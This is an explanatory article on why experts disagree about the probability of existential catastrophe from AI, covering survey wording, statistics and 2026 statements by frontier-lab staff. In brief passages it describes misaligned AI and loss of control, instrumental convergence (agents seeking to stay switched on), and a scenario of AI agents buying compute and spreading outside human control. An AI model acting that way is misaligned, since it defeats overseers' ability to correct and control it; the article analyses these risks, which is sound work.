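# Expert judgement and disagreement about long-run AI risk

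## What is being forecast, and by whom

Specialists who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe. Published estimates of its probability range from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, considers it effectively zero.

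Most well-known estimates fall in between. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk; 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks. Hinton added that anybody who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term doesn't specify an event or a date. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Estimates therefore differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they are answering different questions. Two estimates conflict only if they concern the same outcome by the same date, under the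 same assumptions.

### Outcomes

Even extinction, the narrowest outcome, needs a threshold. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people spent several months forecasting global disasters. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining it as extinction alone, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. The best-known definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids this problem by counting only premature extinction. It also includes permanent and drastic damage to what intelligent life from Earth could have become. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, such damage includes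 irrecoverable collapse and some stranger dystopias.

Researchers differ on whether permanent disempowerment counts if people survive it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used a stricter definition in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study of people with opposed views. They counted an outcome short of extinction only if, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of its 2022 size) or the population stayed below one million. A future in which AI systems make every important decision, nobody can overrule them, and billions of people live in comfort could count under the first definition but not the second. Someone who expects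 that future could therefore give the two teams very different numbers without changing their mind.

"Catastrophe" on its own usually means mass death. The 2022 tournament defined it as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet this definition.

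For both questions, Hadshar reports the median answer of AI experts and the median answer of superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
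| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The same group of AI experts gave answers ranging from 0.02% to 12%, a factor of 600. A journalist could quote either end of that range as what AI experts think about the risk of disaster.

The probabilities are much higher for events below these thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the wave reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

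"Bad outcome" is the loosest category, and people who disagree sharply about narrower categories can give similar forecasts for it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 people they classed as concerned about AI and 11 they classed as sceptics for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The team then asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction through AI, a halving of the population through AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. For this question, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because the second question covered more outcomes and a far longer period, the narrowing cannot be attributed to either change alone.

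### Deadlines

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade", or by 2036, at more than 10% (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the remark correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". This error shortens the forecast period from ten years to about four and more than doubles the implied annual risk.

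Estimates with different deadlines can be compared by converting them to a yearly risk, assuming the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the probability over *T* years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a view that "in some circles is not an extreme position". That is nearly 7% a year, or 51% over a decade. Over the same ten years, the second estimate is therefore about five times the first, although the original figures differ by a factor of three.

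Few forecasters think the risk is constant over time, because the systems they worry about do not exist yet. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk they forecast for this century after 2050. Scaling a forecast for 2100 down to the shorter period therefore does not give a valid forecast for 2030.

Longer-range estimates by individual authors are also hard to compare. Hadshar sets the tournament's results beside two much-cited estimates by the philosophers Toby Ord (10%) and Joe Carlsmith (5%). Ord's estimate covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, and runs to 2120, while Carlsmith's runs to 2070.

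### Conditions

A conditional forecast is a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. In this subject the assumption is usually that AI reaches some level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. For a catastrophe *D* and the arrival of AGI *A*, the overall probability is

P(*D*) = P(*D* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*D* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

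Two people can agree about how dangerous AGI would be and still give very different overall estimates of the risk, because they disagree about when it will arrive. For example, both might think that AGI would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070, and both might ignore the risk if it didn't. If one is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by then and the other is 10% sure, their overall estimates are 18% and 2%.

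Forecasters' answers also change with the assumptions they are given. Among the tournament participants who completed a follow-up questionnaire, the superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, they gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100, and was 7% for 2200. Some of the rise may come from looser wording, because the follow-up question referred to "human extinction" without giving a population threshold or saying that AI had to be the cause. The LEAP survey of mid-2026 used the same event with different assumptions. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

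The thresholds for AGI differ too. Field told his respondents to picture systems that do science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Grace and colleagues asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI includes physical work, so a system could meet the Institute's threshold and still be some way from HLMI.

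Another common assumption is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Grace and colleagues described it to respondents as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, used a threshold of more than three times the recent rate of AI progress. Whether such an acceleration is near is disputed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue as before, or accelerate dramatically.

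### Misalignment and loss of control

Many of the higher estimates rest on the fear that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Uuk and colleagues point out that misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since developers may keep a misaligned system in check with sufficient safety measures. People can also lose control passively, by handing over decisions under competitive pressure until nobody can follow those decisions well enough to step in. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption would make humans lose control even if AI did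 not gain it.

A probability of "loss of control" means little unless the forecaster specifies how bad the loss is and whether it is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of regaining control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues' scale ranges from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

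### The forecasters

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general models. Their staff and leaders know how those models are built and how they behave in testing, often before anyone outside does. Academic researchers and engineers elsewhere in industry know the underlying methods, though many work on a narrow part of the field. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of published researchers, warn that such researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape the technology.

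AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the safety literature, or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers in the sample were slightly less familiar than the other experts with the harder concepts of machine learning, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship programme, so this result is weak. The categories overlap, and Hubinger belongs to two of them.

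Superforecasters bring skill at prediction itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) defines them as people who finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They earned their record mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and Hadshar finds limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Economists and policy researchers, whom LEAP also surveys, know how fast new technologies spread through an economy and how governments respond to danger. Both matter because harm depends on where people use AI and what they do after the first accidents.

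None of these people has a track record of predicting human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of the superforecaster, held experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. Survival would not reveal much about a forecast's accuracy either, since someone who gave extinction a 10% chance also expected to survive. Researchers can score forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, and Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters predict AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. It is uncertain how much accurate predictions of these disasters would reveal about extinction.

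### The first surveys

Systematic attempts to collect such judgements go back to 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. According to Hadshar, the group gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list further surveys of AI experts from 2009, 2011, 2012–13 and every year from 2016 to 2019. They repeated the 2016 survey on a larger scale in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 tournament included superforecasters and rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. It produced the first public forecasts of extinction through AI that superforecasters had made under such incentives. LEAP followed in 2025 and surveys the same panel repeatedly, so researchers can see whether individuals change their minds.

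## What AI researchers say in surveys, and how the wording changes it

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led since 2016. In 2022 her team wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Of the 18,459 authors with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. The team offered each respondent $50, after a pilot in which offering money substantially raised the response rate.

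Grace ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon". The latest full results therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched and before today's systems existed.

### Four questions about extinction

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly every respondent answered this question. Each respondent also received, at random, one of three more direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

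| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

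The question about losing control has the highest median answer, although it describes only one way AI could cause extinction. Extinction by one route can't be more probable than extinction by all routes combined. Different people answered the specific and general questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent as probabilities.

The gap is also smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to give round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, so it doubles from 5% to 10% when the share of a group answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. With samples of this size, a four-point difference in that share could well be due to chance.

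A second odd result is harder to attribute to chance. Fewer people answered 10% or more on the HLMI question than on any of the others, even though two of its features should raise answers. It asks people to assume that very powerful AI arrives, and its worst category covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction only as an example. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so whatever they gave to the good ones was no longer available for the worst.

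Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", a view that is compatible with putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

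### Medians, means and shares

The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the choice of question. Suppose ten researchers put the probability of disaster at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 60%. A journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% (the median), that researchers on average put it at 11.7% (the mean), or that 40% of researchers put it at 10% or more.

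The researcher who answered 60% accounts for just over half of that mean. Without this person, the mean of the other nine is 6.3%, while the median stays at 5%. If the same researcher had said 99%, the mean of all ten would have risen to 15.6%, but the median and the mean of the other nine would not have changed. Because the median describes the person in the middle, it doesn't reflect how alarmed the most alarmed people are. The mean does, so a few of them can dominate it.

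The real surveys show the same effect over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Concern therefore dropped among the more worried half while AI was advancing fast and researchers were bringing forward their dates for HLMI. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 probably does not explain the drop, because respondents who had published at the original two held views very similar to everyone else's.

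The figure is not 5% in every survey. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and her co-authors asked 524 researchers from the same two conferences much the same question. The median respondent gave the extremely bad outcome a 2% chance.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect in the AI Impacts surveys is on forecast dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that question gave a 50% chance by 2116.

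The forecasts for the two events were 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well, even though the events sound almost identical. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), the first public report of the 2022 wave, said its headline date for HLMI "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations.

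Nobody knows what causes the gap. In the January 2024 preprint of the study, Grace and colleagues offer several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for full automation, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. (The most common kind of job they named was computer and mathematical work.)
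- Some people may have thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work.
- Some may have given the date when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only whether it would be possible.

If respondents expected a disruption to science, 2047 is too early as a forecast of what will happen. If they were thinking about adoption, 2116 is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do. Which date is closer to what researchers believe matters a great deal for estimates of risk by 2100, because 2047 falls well before that year and 2116 falls after it.

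A smaller change of wording moved the date of HLMI itself. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would exist after 10, 20 and 40 years. Both kinds of answer describe how the probability rises over time, but the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (2057) for people who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. According to the preprint, the team do not know whether either way of asking is more accurate.

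To blend the forecasts, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. It isn't the date that most respondents gave, and it doesn't show that individual views varied very widely.

Wording effects this large weaken the case for taking any single number literally, as Grace and colleagues say. They cite a more extreme example from the team behind the 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the team asked. People who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave far lower estimates.

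That result affects how to interpret the 5% median. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, but has little sense of how one in twenty differs from one in a million, might write "5%" to mean "small". Grace and colleagues accept that this could affect their respondents too, though they expect researchers' mathematical training to protect them somewhat. They also point out that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If this confusion were the main cause, those respondents should have given lower probabilities, because they would have had more practice with small ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who already find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

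### An open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London chose not to ask for probabilities in their survey. They argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that forecasting questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and leave researchers no room to describe risk in their own terms. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers with recent papers on a preprint archive to take part, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

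In the survey, 3,718 people answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per reply. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk was a category for 3.4% of replies, or about 126.

This figure depends on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. O'Donovan and colleagues' example of disempowerment begins "Eventual disempowerment of humans", which would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and severe enough. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of replies, since some replies may have been counted in more than one. That is more than twice the headline figure, but still a small minority.

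In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. AI Impacts found something similar with its own questions. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both groups. Neither survey suggests that industry researchers as a whole are much more or less worried than academics. "Industry" here covers every kind of firm, and only some of these researchers work at frontier AI companies.

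The UCL team found larger differences when it grouped researchers by whether they consider AGI inevitable. Among those who do, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. Those who do not were more worried about hype (10% compared with 2%).

### How both results can be true

The title of Karanam's article asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, and the subtitle answers that the UCL survey "suggests not". The AI Impacts results seem to contradict this, but the two surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely one particular event is, while the UCL survey asked them to choose one harm from all the possible ones.

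A researcher could put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and be certain that people are already using AI for fraud and propaganda. If asked for the probability of extinction, they would truthfully answer 5%, but they might just as truthfully name misinformation as their biggest worry, because it is happening now and they see its effects every day. In a group of people who all answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, and nobody would name existential risk as their biggest worry.

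The ten invented researchers could produce a similar contrast if only the one who answered 60% named extinction as the main worry. A survey like UCL's would report that 10% of researchers worry most about existential risk. An AI Impacts survey of the same ten people would report a median of 5%, with 40% of them seeing at least a one-in-ten chance.

How much a researcher worries about an outcome depends not only on its probability but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether they feel able to do anything about it. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could reasonably name it as their main worry, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Another, who puts it at 10% but regards it as remote and outside their control, might name job losses. Readers therefore can't infer a probability from the UCL figure, or use the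 AI Impacts median to work out what researchers think governments should deal with first.

AI Impacts' own data suggest that the contrast is due more to the questions than to who answered them. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. So when AI Impacts asked about concern, its respondents put everyday harms first, much as the UCL respondents did.

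But choosing from a list is easier than answering an open question, and this also affects the comparison. For each of the eleven scenarios, including those about AI systems with the wrong goals, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. People may agree that a danger is serious when they see it described, yet not mention it unprompted. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others may never have put a number on the risk of extinction before taking the survey.

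O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this. When they asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that few researchers expect anything out of the ordinary.

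### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argues that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

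His refusal is an example of a second problem. If people who reject the premise tend not to answer, those who remain will be more worried than researchers in general. AI Impacts has several replies to this concern about participation bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who started answering, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that even if the missing 5% were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest then skipped the direct extinction question, the medians would still be 5%.

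For the strongest check, Grace separated out the respondents who had given "very little" or only "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to publicise the danger. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so the headline figure cannot have been produced by an influx of people already worried about AI.

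Lower response rates in two other groups would skew the results in opposite directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates of extinction risk were higher, so the results might have shown slightly more concern if this group had been fully represented.

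The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure includes all 7,595 people who started the survey, while the lower one includes only the 4,260 responses analysed, or 4.3% of those invited. By the second method, AI Impacts' own response rate was 15%, more than three times as high. Grace is defending her own survey against a rival, but this part of the comparison is simple arithmetic.

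None of these checks addresses Dietterich's complaint about suggestion, because everyone who took the survey saw questions that named extinction. The result for people who had barely thought about the subject may even support his complaint, since they had the least basis for a number of their own and so were the most likely to take a cue from the question. Their median of 5% shows that campaigners did not inflate the result, but it also means that many of the answers may have had little thought behind them. A direct test would be to ask similar researchers the same question with and without examples of small probabilities, as the tournament team did with college graduates.

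Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She thinks they matter because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. In 2023, about 1,570 respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have put the chance below 5%, those respondents would still be 8.5% of everyone the survey reached, so the assumption would still be false.

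## What people at frontier AI companies say

Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence of what staff at frontier AI companies think, because those staff are only part of the industry samples. Ezra Karger and his colleagues have surveyed a sample from the AI industry, and other researchers have interviewed company staff. But most of the public record consists of statements people volunteered in posts, interviews, open letters and conversations with journalists. Such statements show that somebody inside a company holds a view, but not how common it is.

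Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on a narrower subject. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and drew on employees' answers about how they used Anthropic's models. METR (2026) concluded in a review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. A staff survey on human extinction would face the same problems, and would also ask about something nobody has experienced, whereas Anthropic's employees were describing a tool they used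 at work.

### Estimates by leaders and researchers

Even people who run, advise or work for these companies differ widely on what will happen and by when, as seven statements from 2025 and 2026 show.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | By September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | Up to 20% |
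| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Catastrophe from AI | None | Declined to give a figure |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" happen |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
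| Paul Christiano, member of OpenAI's board | September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |

Only Hubinger gave an outcome, a deadline and a probability. His figure and Nanda's are lower limits, so either man's own estimate of the risk could be 11% or 60%.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the figures for Amodei and Musk. Amodei's 25% is the top of the 10% to 25% range Scribner reports for him. His phrase "really, really badly" could cover outcomes that most people survive, so it's unclear how much of the 25% is extinction. Axios also notes that inside a company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number this way has not calculated it and would probably not defend it against 5% or 20%.

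Other leaders have described the danger without estimating its probability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People with quite different estimates of extinction risk could share this judgement about whether safety methods are keeping up.

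In a personal essay, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. He called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Ball's scenario would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never regain control.

In late September, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before its stock market flotation. Companies list risks in flotation documents partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the warning reveals little about how likely Anthropic's leaders think these outcomes are.

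### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. In an interview a day later, he said that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

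Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they work under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he didn't call it fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

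Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone but gave no probability, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could truthfully say the same. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave a probability, but it covered the next ten years rather than the rest of the decade, so he could still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

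Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, also supported Coxon. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger and Marks were both still employees when they wrote this (Fortune, 2026), so at least these two could publicly disagree with their company's more reassuring messages.

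Marks is in a good position to know how opinion in the industry varies with seniority, at least at Anthropic, but he published no data to support his claim. If he is right, a survey that weighted all employees equally would understate how concerned the decision-makers are.

Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, humanity will permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die".

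Like the forecasts conditional on AGI, this one is compatible with a wide range of p(doom) figures, because he doesn't say in the quoted remarks how likely companies are to go ahead in that way. He also now has some influence over what one of those companies does.

Nanda gave his estimate in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. He called a risk of that size "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade collected testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind so that worried insiders could speak to the public directly. The testimonies put the views of named insiders on record, but they are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks because the project was meant for people who were worried.

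### Low estimates and refusals to estimate

Not everyone who has held a senior role at a company building large AI models gives a high estimate of the risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, considers it effectively zero.

Hassabis has a different reason for not giving a p(doom) figure. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a figure would imply more precision than anybody has, but that he thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. In one of the Palisade videos, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. Neither man said the risk was low, and Ceron Uribe also described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

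Few of the statements of September 2026 give low estimates of extinction risk, but this is weak evidence that few people at the companies hold them. An engineer who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to resign over it, record a video about it or reply to a colleague's viral post.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger number of employees had taken a public position in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open statement first published with 1,171 signatures from staff of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They also wrote that competition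 makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everybody down together don't yet exist.

The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. She stresses that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

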